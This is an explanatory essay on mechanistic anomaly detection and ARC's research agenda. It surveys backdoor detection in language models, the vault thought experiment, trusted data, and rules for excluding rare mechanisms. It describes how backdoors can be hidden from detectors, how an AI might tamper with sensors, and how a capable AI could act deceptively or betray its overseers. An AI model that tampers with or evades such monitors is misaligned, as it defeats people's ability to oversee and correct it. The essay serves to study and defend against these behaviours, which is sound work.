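Experiments on models at rest show how hard the search can be. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an attempt to find a backdoor related to Harry Potter by letting the model write freely, in which only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, tested three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger. None recovered the real trigger, and the strings they found instead were ones that bypass a model's safety training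 in general. Checking candidate strings was much easier than finding them. Ranking candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked.

Some backdoors can nevertheless be detected from a model's weights alone. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger this way for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker knew the method and hid the backdoor from it, the success rate fell to 0 of 16. A method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead checks inputs as they arrive. It caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate of 5%, across 40 test settings covering two attacks and four models. The two methods were tested on different models and attacks, so these results do not measure how much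 easier it is to detect a backdoor when a triggered input arrives.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer checking for backdoors as inputs arrive. Cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no efficient method can find by inspecting the model beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore studied a game in which the defender sees an input. An attacker chooses a function, then receives a randomly drawn trigger and must change the function's answer on that trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given. Because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, a detector of unusual inputs can do no better than guess.

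For some functions, a detector that examines the mechanism can succeed. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input to reach an answer. If a tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints and its inputs are random bits, a random input has less than one chance in a million of needing 30 or more questions. If an attacker may change the answer on no more than one input in a billion billion, the altered tree will almost always need at least 30 questions to single out the trigger, so the defender can detect it just by counting the questions.

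Under standard cryptographic assumptions, though, no efficient detector that works on arrival can win the game for every reasonably sized circuit. Such a detector must also check every input before the model's output can do harm, and it cannot tell a developer before release whether the model has a backdoor. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner still considers detection on arrival the more tractable approach, and arguably sufficient.

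## Choosing the behaviour to explain and the trusted data

A detector needs something to compare incoming inputs with, so the vault's owner has to choose which of the system's behaviours the detector should explain, and then collect cases where that behaviour comes about in an acceptable way.

### A behaviour too specific to be a coincidence

Suppose the owner chooses to explain "the alarm stays silent". On most nights the alarm is silent because nobody tries to break in, but sometimes it is silent because the battery is flat. A flat battery is not tampering, so those nights belong in the trusted set. If they make up one silent night in a hundred, any explanation that covers 99.9% of silent nights must include flat batteries. A robber who drains the battery would then pass the test, because the alarm would be silent for one of its normal reasons.

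The cameras are unlikely to show a diamond staying in the vault by accident. Each part of the pattern that ARC wants explained rules out some rival explanation. Random noise would not form a picture of a diamond, a fault in one camera would not produce matching views from other angles, and a passing reflection would not last for an hour. If each of three cameras wrongly showed a diamond in one frame in a thousand, and their faults were independent, all three would do so together in one frame in a billion. That leaves causes that affect all the cameras at once, such as a real diamond or a person who has tampered with every camera. Making the behaviour more specific does little to distinguish between these two, so the owner also needs trusted data.

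The owner can choose to explain how often a pattern occurs or how much more often it occurs than chance would predict. In the glider example, the pattern occurs a hundred times as often as it would if the sensors were independent, so about one pair of firings in a hundred is a coincidence. An explanation of how often the pattern occurs has to include these coincidences. They don't contribute to the excess over chance, so an explanation of that excess can leave them out.

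The sensors can fire together more often than independent sensors would only if the trusted set includes cases without a diamond. Xu described to Filan a camera and a scale that both respond to a diamond, which is present half the time. Both sensors fire in 50% of cases, whereas independent sensors that each fired half the time would both fire in only 25%. If every trusted case had a diamond, both sensors would always fire. Two unrelated sensors stuck on "yes" would do the same, so their agreement would be no evidence of a common cause. With a diamond in 99% of cases, the difference from independent sensors is less than one percentage point.

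A behaviour can also be too specific. If the owner asks why the forecast shows one exact image, the explanation must also cover the lighting and the dust on the pedestal, and hardly any trusted cases show the behaviour.

### Examining the forecast and not the planner

Xu pictures the vault's AI as three networks in a row. A policy proposes an action, a predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the vault takes it, and an image classifier checks the forecast for a diamond. Xu would examine the predictor and the classifier together and leave out the policy. The explanation then covers why an action leads to a forecast with a diamond, but not how the policy came up with the action. The detector works on the forecast, not on footage recorded afterwards, so it can flag an action before the vault takes it.

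Xu had first suggested examining all three networks. Filan replied with a hypothetical case in which the AI can keep the diamond only by beating the devil at chess. A policy that has only built walls now has to choose chess moves, which looks like a new mechanism even though the plan is harmless. Leaving out the policy removes that source of false positives, but the predictor still has to predict how the game will go. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

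The vault in the 2021 report separates planning from forecasting because its designers built it that way. But Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic system would guide the search with a trained policy or learned shortcuts, each of which is another learned model that might contain knowledge its users lack.

As Filan objected, a single large network may have no boundary between planning and forecasting. Xu's fallback is a separate predictor, which works only if it can predict as much as the policy can. For example, the policy might choose a plan that leads a guard to swap the diamond for a fake. If the predictor misses the swap, it forecasts a diamond for the normal reason, and the detector accepts the plan. Xu tentatively suggested using some form of ELK to find out whether the two can predict the same things, but ELK is the problem the detector was meant to solve. Xu's choice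 of component therefore suits systems that developers deliberately build in parts, but Filan's objection still applies to networks trained as a single piece.

Experimenters working with ordinary classifiers and language models usually avoid the question by examining the whole network, but they still have to choose a behaviour. Keenan and colleagues use the model's actual answer, because someone defending a deployed model does not have the correct answers.

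### What a million clean cases guarantee

Xu argues that if a million trusted cases contain no bad behaviour and later cases come from the same source, the AI cannot be misbehaving much more often than once in a million cases, or someone would have seen it. The calculations in the rest of this passage apply textbook statistics to Xu's example and are not Xu's or ARC's.

If a harmful mechanism operates in each case with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the mechanism has not appeared, then with 95% confidence

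p < 3/n.

The limit is 3 in a million for a million cases and 3 in a thousand for a thousand cases. The same limit applies to all harmful mechanisms combined, if people can tell that none of the cases was harmful.

This is weak protection for a system that searches through plans. If 3 plans in a million involve tampering, a search through ten million will find about thirty of them, and it will favour them if they look good on camera. The limit also no longer holds if the cases start to come from a different source, such as a new gang of robbers. A clean set cannot show that the AI is safe to leave alone, but it is more useful as a reference for a detector, which has to catch the rare harmful case when it occurs.

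The detector will also flag harmless cases, possibly far more often than the one in a million that Xu expected. Each harmless mechanism missing from the trusted set is probably about that rare, but thousands may be missing, and their probabilities add up.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the total. Assume for simplicity that each case uses one mechanism. The probability that the next case uses a mechanism absent from the sample is then approximately

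(number of mechanisms that appeared exactly once) / n.

The reason is that a new case is in almost the same position as a case removed at random from the million. The removed case's mechanism is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. If 5,000 mechanisms each appeared once, the estimated chance that a new case has an unfamiliar mechanism is 5,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.5%. A detector that flags every unfamiliar mechanism would therefore flag about one harmless case in 200, more than 1,600 times the limit for harmful mechanisms.

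The two figures differ because people decide what counts as harmful before they collect the cases, whereas the sample determines which mechanisms are unfamiliar. A sample can contain no harmful cases, but it will nearly always lack some of the rare harmless mechanisms. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view. Each might be as rare as tampering, so frequency alone could not distinguish them from it. ARC still considers such false positives mild and manageable as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

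Xu's remedy is to keep a list of accepted mechanisms. People inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the list if it turns out to be harmless, so the false positive rate falls as the list grows. Xu thinks this could work if the world changes slowly enough for people to take their time over each case. But at a false positive rate of 0.5%, they would have up to 5,000 flags to inspect in the next million cases. They would also need to recognise tampering, because the detector will pass any form of it that they add to the list by mistake.

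### How anyone knows that the set is clean

Most researchers start by assuming that the trusted set is clean. Jenner describes the model's behaviour on trusted inputs as normal "by assumption". Keenan and colleagues ask for a set on which people trust the mechanisms behind the model's outputs, not just the outputs. They concede that such a set may be hard to obtain, although their detector tolerates a little contamination. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a backdoor experiment but not in the vault example, because successful tampering would also produce a million pictures of a safe-looking diamond.

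Xu told Filan that this question was complicated and suggested an untrained policy as one possible starting point. Its weights are random, so its actions are incoherent and it cannot hack every sensor. If a diamond appears on camera while this policy runs the vault, it appears because it is really there. One could then ask whether diamonds appear for the same reason under a trained policy. This baseline rules out tampering by the AI but not by a robber. An untrained policy also can't stop a competent thief, so most of its good outcomes would come from times when nobody tried to steal the diamond.

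Christiano and colleagues wanted to use a weak AI to produce a reporter's training data. That AI would provide more varied cases, although someone would have to remove examples of blatant tampering. People can also go into the vault afterwards and test the stone. Christiano and colleagues treat such a visitor as one more sensor, and in their worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself, but a weak AI is unlikely to manage that.

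The 2021 report's suggestions for reducing errors in a reporter's training labels would help here too. Developers could train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and keep only the cases where people remain confident. They could also recheck the few examples that most affect the result. Christiano and colleagues think that realistic care might reduce the error rate to about one in a billion.

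Nobody could confirm that rate by spot checks, because the 3/n rule would require rechecking three billion randomly chosen cases without finding an error. Another drawback of discarding doubtful cases is that it removes clumsy tampering but leaves any tampering that looks perfect. We therefore have to base our confidence in the set mainly on how the cases came about, especially on what the AI and the robbers could do at the time.

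That kind of confidence is hardest to justify for the cases that would make the set more diverse. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that a trusted set probably can't be both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI. Sophisticated defences have to come from a capable AI, which may already be doing small harmful things that nobody notices, and these would be precedents in the trusted data for a later betrayal.

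A narrow trusted set avoids this but produces more false positives. Matolcsi expects them constantly, for example whenever a robber brings a slightly different kind of drill, while others at ARC expected only more outlandish events to cause them. Matolcsi adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, since nobody has a working algorithm to settle it.

The doubt about diversity is convincing for AI systems that can tamper without people noticing. For weaker systems, experimenters can measure how much a narrow trusted set weakens detection. The Alice and Bob tests in *mad research update*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, do this by training the detector only on easy examples. An owner is in a similar position, because the easy cases are the ones people can check. Jenner lists the difference between trusted and new data among the features that may make a task hard, and wants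 experiments to show which matter most.

Xu thinks the problem becomes simpler if the AI only predicts and doesn't act. The trusted set then has to exclude cases in which the predictor expects tampering, and the owner could use recordings from before any capable AI had access to the vault. This assumes the predictor is honest, meaning it is only trying to predict. Filan pointed out that a network trained to predict might instead be trying to fool its users, and Xu called the assumption unrealistic in a variety of cases. If it is false, clean recordings are not enough. Even if every diamond in them is real, the predictor may have forecast them correctly only so that people would keep using it, and that motive would be part of the normal reason.

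### Adding a sixth camera

A trusted set reflects the sensors the owner had when collecting it. Filan asked what would happen if the AI improved those sensors, for instance by keeping the people who watch the cameras healthy or helping them concentrate. Better observers might agree with one another more often, and a detector could flag the change even though it is an improvement. Xu's baseline is to leave such upgrades to humans. People could still ask the AI for things they can specify through past observations, such as food or iron, but Xu was unsure how they would ask for a better camera.

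If the owner adds a sixth camera, the normal reason still refers only to the original five, and the AI ignores the new one when it chooses actions. To include it, the owner has to collect a new trusted set in which all six cameras show the diamond, using the first five to check that the diamond is really there. Xu would make such changes gradually, so that each change leaves some sensors as they were. Someone who replaced every camera at once would no longer know how the cameras work and could not check the new set against anything. Xu had not thought the procedure through and regarded it as mostly outside the scope of the current work.

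Any tampering that fools the first five cameras will enter the new set as a clean case unless the sixth camera reveals it. The owner should therefore investigate any case where the sixth camera disagrees with the others before discarding it, because either the new camera is faulty or the old ones have been showing something false. False positives will be more common at first because the new set starts small. If it has 10,000 cases and 200 mechanisms appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 2% of new cases will use a mechanism the set lacks.

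## Deciding whether a new case has the same reason

Once the owner has chosen a behaviour and collected a trusted set, the detector needs an explanation of the behaviour on that set and a way to check whether the explanation also covers a new case. In ARC's glider example, a person can find the explanation and check a new case against it by hand.

### From an explanation to a glider detector

The scientists have two sensors, A and B, and a model that reproduces their readings. In the A-B pattern, B fires exactly 100 steps after A. This happens on 0.01% of time steps, 100 times as often as expected by chance. ARC supposes that the model fills a large grid at random, giving each cell a 10% chance of being alive, then runs the game of life for 1,000 steps and outputs what each sensor would report.

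The crudest explanation of the model's output treats all cells as independent at every step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, these rules leave about 5% alive after one step. The same calculation gives about 0.75% after the second step, which is too low because live cells tend to be next to one another by then. It eventually predicts an almost empty grid, whereas a real one keeps some stable debris. These errors matter little here. The main problem is that treating all cells as independent makes the two sensors independent too, so the estimate for the A-B pattern is only 0.0001%.

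A better explanation adds that a glider can produce the pattern. The chance that a glider's five live cells appear at any given cell of the starting grid is about 0.004%. (One way to get this figure is to multiply 0.1⁵, the chance that five particular cells are all alive, by the four shapes a glider takes as it moves, ignoring the cells that must be dead.) Since most of the grid soon empties, a glider on the right diagonal probably has a clear path. If it does, following the rules step by step shows that it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This raises the estimate for the A-B pattern to about 0.004%, 40 times the old one.

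This explanation has the form "X and Y often happen, and together they produce an A-B pattern", where X is a glider appearing and Y is nothing getting in its way. To judge a new case, a program checks whether X and Y both happened in the model's grid. If they did, the pattern is due to a glider; otherwise, it is a coincidence or another mechanism produced it.

Suppose one glider passes A and a different one hits B at the right moment. The sensors show the usual pattern, but no glider travelled from A to B, so the check fails. It also fails if a glider passes A and crashes, and a new glider then forms nearby and continues to B. A harder case is a glider that hits one piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and hits a second piece that happens to repair it. ARC would probably not count this as a glider unless such repairs were common in the training data. ARC hopes to count gliders that form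 in unusual ways, but that requires further changes to the method.

The estimate of 0.004% is still less than half the true rate of 0.01%, partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the start. A detector based on this explanation would flag those gliders too, although they are ordinary. ARC accepts the rough figure for illustration, since a little more work would improve it.

The check is easy here because the explanation consists of two events that either happened or didn't. An explanation of a neural network might instead consist of estimated averages and correlations, so the detector would have to work out how much of a particular case the explanation captures. ARC is tentatively optimistic that this is possible but warns that it may be a major extra requirement.

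### When a behaviour has several reasons

A fuller explanation would list more than one way to get an A-B pattern. In ARC's illustration, a glider causes it on 0.004% of steps and both sensors fire by coincidence on 0.0001%. On another 0.000001%, an "acorn", a small pattern that expands as it evolves, appears between the sensors and sets off both. (ARC isn't sure that acorns can do this.) A detector that accepted every reason on the list would accept coincidences and acorns as gliders.

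The scientists can't just exclude these, because the explanation is only a long series of deductions about a model, and no part of it is labeled "glider" or "acorn". They can say that gliders are the main source of the pattern, so they might require that gliders account for at least 99.9% of it.

By ARC's figures, gliders cause 97.5% of all A-B patterns but 99.975% of the surplus over chance, which coincidences don't add to. Gliders therefore meet the threshold only if the scientists ask for an explanation of the surplus.

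Some rare alternative will remain however carefully the scientists specify the behaviour. For example, someone could build a machine inside the game of life to convince the scientists that a glider is there. The equivalent in the vault is sensor tampering. Even if the trusted set contains no tampering, the predictor may give it some small probability, and the best explanation of the predictor's forecasts would then include tampering.

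### A rule for leaving reasons out

Christiano's 2022 post for ARC proposes a rule for this situation. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Some of these reasons are bad, and the owner doesn't know which. But the owner has prepared the trusted set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together account for no more than a small share, ε, of the behaviour. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

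Σ_{k∈S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For each new case, the detector looks for the plausibly good set of reasons that accounts for the least of it, and flags the case if that set fails to account for it. This is equivalent to testing every plausibly good set. One of these sets contains all the good reasons and no bad ones. The owner can't tell which one it is, but a case that passes with every set must pass with that one.

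Suppose the door keeps robbers out in 60% of the trusted cases, a guard stops them in 39.95%, and a third mechanism accounts for the remaining 0.05%. With ε = 0.1%, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99.9% of those cases.

| Reasons in the set | Share of the behaviour | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| Door, guard and rare mechanism | 100% | Yes |
| Door and guard | 99.95% | Yes |
| Door and rare mechanism | 60.05% | No |
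| Guard and rare mechanism | 40% | No |
| Any one alone | 60% or less | No |

The door and the guard belong to both plausibly good sets, so the detector passes any case that the door or the guard explains. It flags a case that depends on the rare mechanism, because the set with only the door and the guard doesn't explain it. The detector does this whether the mechanism is tampering or a harmless event, such as a power cut that traps the robber in a lift. If the mechanism is harmless, it causes a false positive in about one ordinary case in 2,000.

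When the reasons are separate, as here, the rule flags exactly the reasons whose share is at most ε. The owner therefore wants ε to be larger than the share of tampering but smaller than that of any harmless reason worth accepting. If ε were 0.01%, the detector would have to accept the rare mechanism even if it were tampering.

There may be no suitable value of ε. Suppose the diamond stays safe for a thousand equally common reasons, each accounting for 0.1% of cases, and ε is again 0.1%. A set that leaves out any one reason still covers 99.9% of cases. For every new case, some plausibly good set therefore lacks the relevant reason, so the detector flags everything. Halving ε to 0.05% would make the detector accept all thousand reasons. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 cases known to be free of tampering are enough to justify an ε of 0.1%, and about 6,000 to justify 0.05%. More trusted data can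 therefore reduce false positives even if it contains no new mechanisms.

Christiano's other remedy is to have the AI propose a range of plans whose reasons occur in about the same proportions as in the trusted set. This should help if the detector judges the plans together. Any set of reasons that covers 99.9% of the trusted cases would then cover about 99.9% of the plans, but a range would fail if a tenth of its plans relied on tampering. However, the owner could no longer pick only the most promising plan.

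Real explanations rarely divide so neatly, since several mechanisms can contribute to one forecast. If the door accounts for 70% of the reason the diamond looks safe in a new case and the rare mechanism accounts for 30%, the set with only the door and the guard explains 70% of that case. The owner must then decide how low this fraction can go before the plan is unacceptable. Christiano replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores the rest. The rule is otherwise the same, and in 2022 ARC was quite optimistic that it would carry over.

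### Simplest explanation or any explanation

ARC originally hoped to use only the simplest explanation that covered most of the behaviour. Mentioning acorns makes an explanation longer but helps it cover hardly any more A-B patterns, so the simplest one should leave them out. The detector would then flag acorns without considering any other explanation.

This approach can produce far fewer false positives. With a thousand equally common reasons and a threshold of 99.9%, the simplest explanation leaves out one reason, perhaps whichever takes longest to describe. The detector would then flag 0.1% of ordinary cases instead of all of them.

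But the simplest explanation may cover something that the owner wants to exclude. For example, 100 lines might be enough to describe a general mechanism that covers both live footage and a recording substituted by a thief, and excluding the recording might take another 20. A detector that relied on the simplest explanation would use the 100-line one and accept the recording. Under Christiano's rule, the 120-line explanation would also count if the detector could reach it by leaving something out. That explanation doesn't cover the recording, so the detector would flag the theft.

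ARC thought that looking for the simplest explanation worked better than other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but not in every case. By 2022 it preferred to flag a case if any sufficiently complete explanation failed to cover it. This is safer against tampering, but it requires a new search for such an explanation in each case, and the search can succeed by exploiting an irrelevant detail.

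### Splitting an explanation on an irrelevant fact

Suppose the diamond is safe at 9:14:07 in the morning because the door held, as it usually does. The ordinary explanation is "the door holds, so the diamond stays". One can split it into two parts:

- "It is not 9:14:07, the door holds, and the diamond stays."
- "It is 9:14:07, the door holds, and the diamond stays."

If the trusted cases are spread evenly over the day, only one in 86,400 falls in that second. The part about all other times covers about 99.999% of the behaviour, well above the 99.9% threshold, but it doesn't cover the new case, so the detector flags the case even though the door worked normally. The same argument applies to every other second of the day, so the detector flags every case.

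ARC uses the Game of Life to illustrate the problem. If each cell starts alive with probability 10%, only 0.01% of starting grids have any given four cells all alive. A program can pick four cells that start alive in the new case, and an explanation that covers only grids where those four aren't all alive loses almost nothing on the training data but fails on the new case.

Splitting an argument in this way is valid. A mathematician can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the second proof never uses X. But it is a mistake to treat each half as a separate reason. Christiano wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that is free to sort individual cases into good and bad.

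Requiring the simplest explanation would rule out the split, because mentioning the time makes the explanation longer for no benefit. ARC instead hoped to prevent the split through the structure of explanations, and suggested two ways to do so.

One approach is to check which assumptions an explanation actually uses. The reasoning about the door never depends on the time, so it also works at 9:14:07, and the detector could count the restricted explanation as covering that case. This would require a precise test of whether an argument uses an assumption, and such a test might be easy to fool. For example, an argument could include the time in a calculation that doesn't affect the result.

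The other suggestion is to fix one explanation of the trusted set in advance and allow the detector only to remove parts of it. If the explanation doesn't refer to the time, removing parts cannot produce one that excludes 9:14:07. Christiano's version of the rule works this way, since every sub-explanation has to come from the same original.

This looks like the more promising repair, but it depends on having a good original explanation. If a network uses different mechanisms by day and by night, its explanation should distinguish them. But if a careless search splits one mechanism into thousands of fragments, each may have a share below ε, and the detector will again flag everything. As in Thomas Read's backdoor example, the result depends heavily on how one divides up the computation. ARC considered both repairs plausible but had not shown that either works.

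### What could serve as an explanation

The rule requires explanations precise enough for a program to use. ARC's main candidate is the *heuristic argument*, which it set out in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument gives only a best estimate, which further arguments can change. Its basic assumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone points out a connection.

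In Xu's example of a camera and a scale, let C be 1 when the camera detects a diamond and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the scale. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 25% for how often both are 1. Now suppose someone points out that, inside the model, one diamond determines both readings. This gives C and S a covariance of 0.25, and the estimate becomes

E[CS] = E[C]E[S] + Cov(C, S) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5,

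which is correct. The deduction that leads from the diamond to the covariance is the explanation of the surplus. If a thief controlled both sensors, a different deduction would lead to the same total.

*Cumulant propagation* applies this idea to neural networks. Cumulants are statistics such as averages, variances and covariances, and higher-order ones that measure how three or more quantities vary together. The method uses the cumulants of the inputs to estimate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output, without running the network on any particular input. This traces the variation in an output back to its sources, and ARC thought one could then ask how much of a new case came from the same sources. In 2022 about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations in this way. It was working on backdoors in the special case where covariances alone accurately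 predict how much a model's output varies on the trusted set.

*Causal scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers another possible definition. Researchers state which parts of a network they think matter for some behaviour. They then replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with ones from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. A detector could apply this test to a new case. If the output changes when the detector replaces activations that made no difference on the trusted set, the output probably depends on a new mechanism. Christiano thought causal scrubbing could replace heuristic arguments in ARC's plan, and expected the two to run into similar difficulties.

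Causal scrubbing judges an explanation by experiments on a sample of inputs, so a part that matters once in a billion cases would usually seem irrelevant. ARC wants explanations that are *mechanistic*, a term it has not formally defined. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour already examined.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the correct mechanistic estimate is the sum of the known outputs divided by the number of possible inputs, here about 0.0001. The estimate is this low because the 100 results contain no reason for the other inputs to give 1, although this seems perverse. If the network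 does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and only that explanation should change the estimate.

For the same reason, knowing that the diamond stayed in the vault for a million nights does not explain why it stayed. It may justify confidence that the diamond will be there tomorrow, but it gives the detector no mechanism to check.

### Facts that have no further explanation

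Some of what a network does may have no deeper reason. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often occur together in its training data. An explanation has to take such facts as given. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi asks what else an explanation should be allowed to take as given. If it could assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it would perfectly explain the model's behavior on the trusted set but would not rule out deception.

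In a 2026 reply to the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its view had changed. In 2025 ARC had expected to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that a purely computational system does. For example, it would like to derive how much losing a queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning from the model's internal workings, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would assume only facts about the source of the data, and would prefer the simplest ones. It would be simpler to assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" than that a particular model always behaves well, since the latter fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

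This partly answers Matolcsi's objection by giving a reason to reject "the model behaves well" as a starting point. Mike Winer of ARC adds that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. Researchers can therefore learn about nature from samples while insisting on a mechanistic account of the model. The distinction is less reassuring if a capable AI helped produce the data, as it might have in the vault. ARC has not yet tested its approach to separating facts about data from facts about the model.

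### ARC's work since 2025

Matolcsi concluded in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC had nothing "close to a working algorithm" for detecting anomalies from a set of examples, and no idea what one would look like. Matolcsi found this more worrying than any particular theoretical obstacle, but admitted to never having fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) of ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's work.

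Christiano's rule requires an explanation, a way of dividing it into parts, and a measure of how much of a case each part covers, but it supplies none of these, so it is not the missing algorithm. ARC has recently concentrated on the explanation.

In 2025 ARC adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output better than one can by running it on random inputs. The main application is estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three occurring together is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one example would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can measure each one separately, using about three million inputs in total.

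ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every network architecture, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time, if given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as large as the network.

As first stated, this had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. A detector needs a similar safeguard, because an "explanation" that recorded only how often the diamond appears safe would match the trusted set exactly but be useless for judging a new plan.

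ARC has since achieved its goal for one kind of network, multilayer perceptrons (simple networks of successive layers) with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a refined form of cumulant propagation that estimated these networks' average output without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it was more accurate than sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for speed.

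Cumulant propagation did even better on rare outputs. Random sampling with N inputs gives almost no information about an event whose probability is far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%.

These networks have random weights and have learned nothing, so they have no normal reason for showing a diamond. In a trained network, particular relationships among many neurons can become much more important, and the method would need extra information about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

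Progress on explanations has not yet produced a plan for the detector. In June 2026 Winer could not begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that mechanistic explanations should still help people define what they want in terms of what causes their observations. But he had done little recent work on this, because the main bottleneck was probably finding explanations at all. Even with an explanation, computing time remains a question, which ARC discusses in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*.

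Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

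## Allowing safe outcomes that come about in new ways

Christiano's rule treats any mechanism that is rare enough on the trusted set as possible tampering. But a good mechanism can also be rare there because nobody has needed it yet.

ARC describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a robber, or a robber takes it and tampers with the sensors to hide the loss. ARC believes its approach can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence, but it may also distinguish a clever defence from no robbery attempt. If the trusted set contains only cases without a robbery attempt, the defence is as new as the tampering, and the detector flags both. This can happen even if the predictor understands exactly how the defence works.

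The game of life has the same problem. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Suppose one forms by chance and its gliders each set off sensor A and then sensor B. Anyone watching the grid would say that a glider caused each A-B pattern. But the scientists' explanation covers how gliders arise as well as how they travel, and in that explanation a glider arises because its five cells happened to be in the starting grid. That isn't true of the gun's gliders, so the detector flags them. ARC calls this appropriate for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. If nobody can overcome this problem, the detector might still be useful, but it would not solve ELK.

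Adding glider guns to the trusted set would fix the problem, but the scientists may not be able to get examples they trust. Glider guns might appear only in worlds that also contain complex AI systems, which could tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the examples.

Matolcsi describes a version of this problem in the vault, where no example in the trusted set involves nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's so that the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle and still exclude sensor tampering. Others at ARC expect such false positives to be rarer, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it needs a solution either way.

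### When people can inspect whatever is new

A detector that flags everything new is good enough in some settings. For example, Xu's growing list of accepted mechanisms suits an AI that only needs to do things people understand.

According to ARC, stopping the system and examining the case is not enough when stopping might cause a catastrophe, or when people cannot judge the case even after the detector has flagged it.

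In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth and will kill everyone unless the AI does something drastic to deflect it. The AI has never deflected a meteor before, but it has also never started a robot rebellion while people were distracted by one. A detector that flags everything new would flag either plan, and people would have to work out which it was before the meteor arrived. Delay would also be harmful in the nanobot battle, because pausing the AI's swarm to inspect it would let the robber's swarm leave with the diamond.

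An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. ARC expects that in many cases it could carry out plans no human understands, as long as the diamond's image reaches the camera in the same way as before. How far this extends depends on how the model organises its computation. For ELK, though, ARC considers it absolutely necessary to handle situations unlike those in the trusted set. In other uses, such as catching a model that has only pretended to behave well, it may be acceptable to flag these situations for people to examine.

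Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. But if ARC could build a detector for familiar situations, Xu would be surprised if it couldn't extend the detector to new ones, because there seemed to be many ways to try. Xu thought the method would not be very useful for ELK without that extension.

### The normal reason for the picture, any reason for the diamond

Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but allows it to be in the room for any reason. The detector therefore needs to check only how the diamond's presence in the room leads to its picture on the screen. It should ignore a new wall, a game of chess against the devil or a swarm of nanobots, because these only change why the diamond is in the room. It should flag a hacked camera, because that changes how the picture is produced. Similarly, if the AI were protecting people instead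 of a diamond, it could build an unprecedented shield against meteors, as long as people appear alive and well on camera because they are.

A reader called Vaniver argued in the comments on ARC's 2022 post that the typical important case is one where we want something done in a new way. If nobody has ever cured a certain cancer, a new drug can't cure it "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for a new one.

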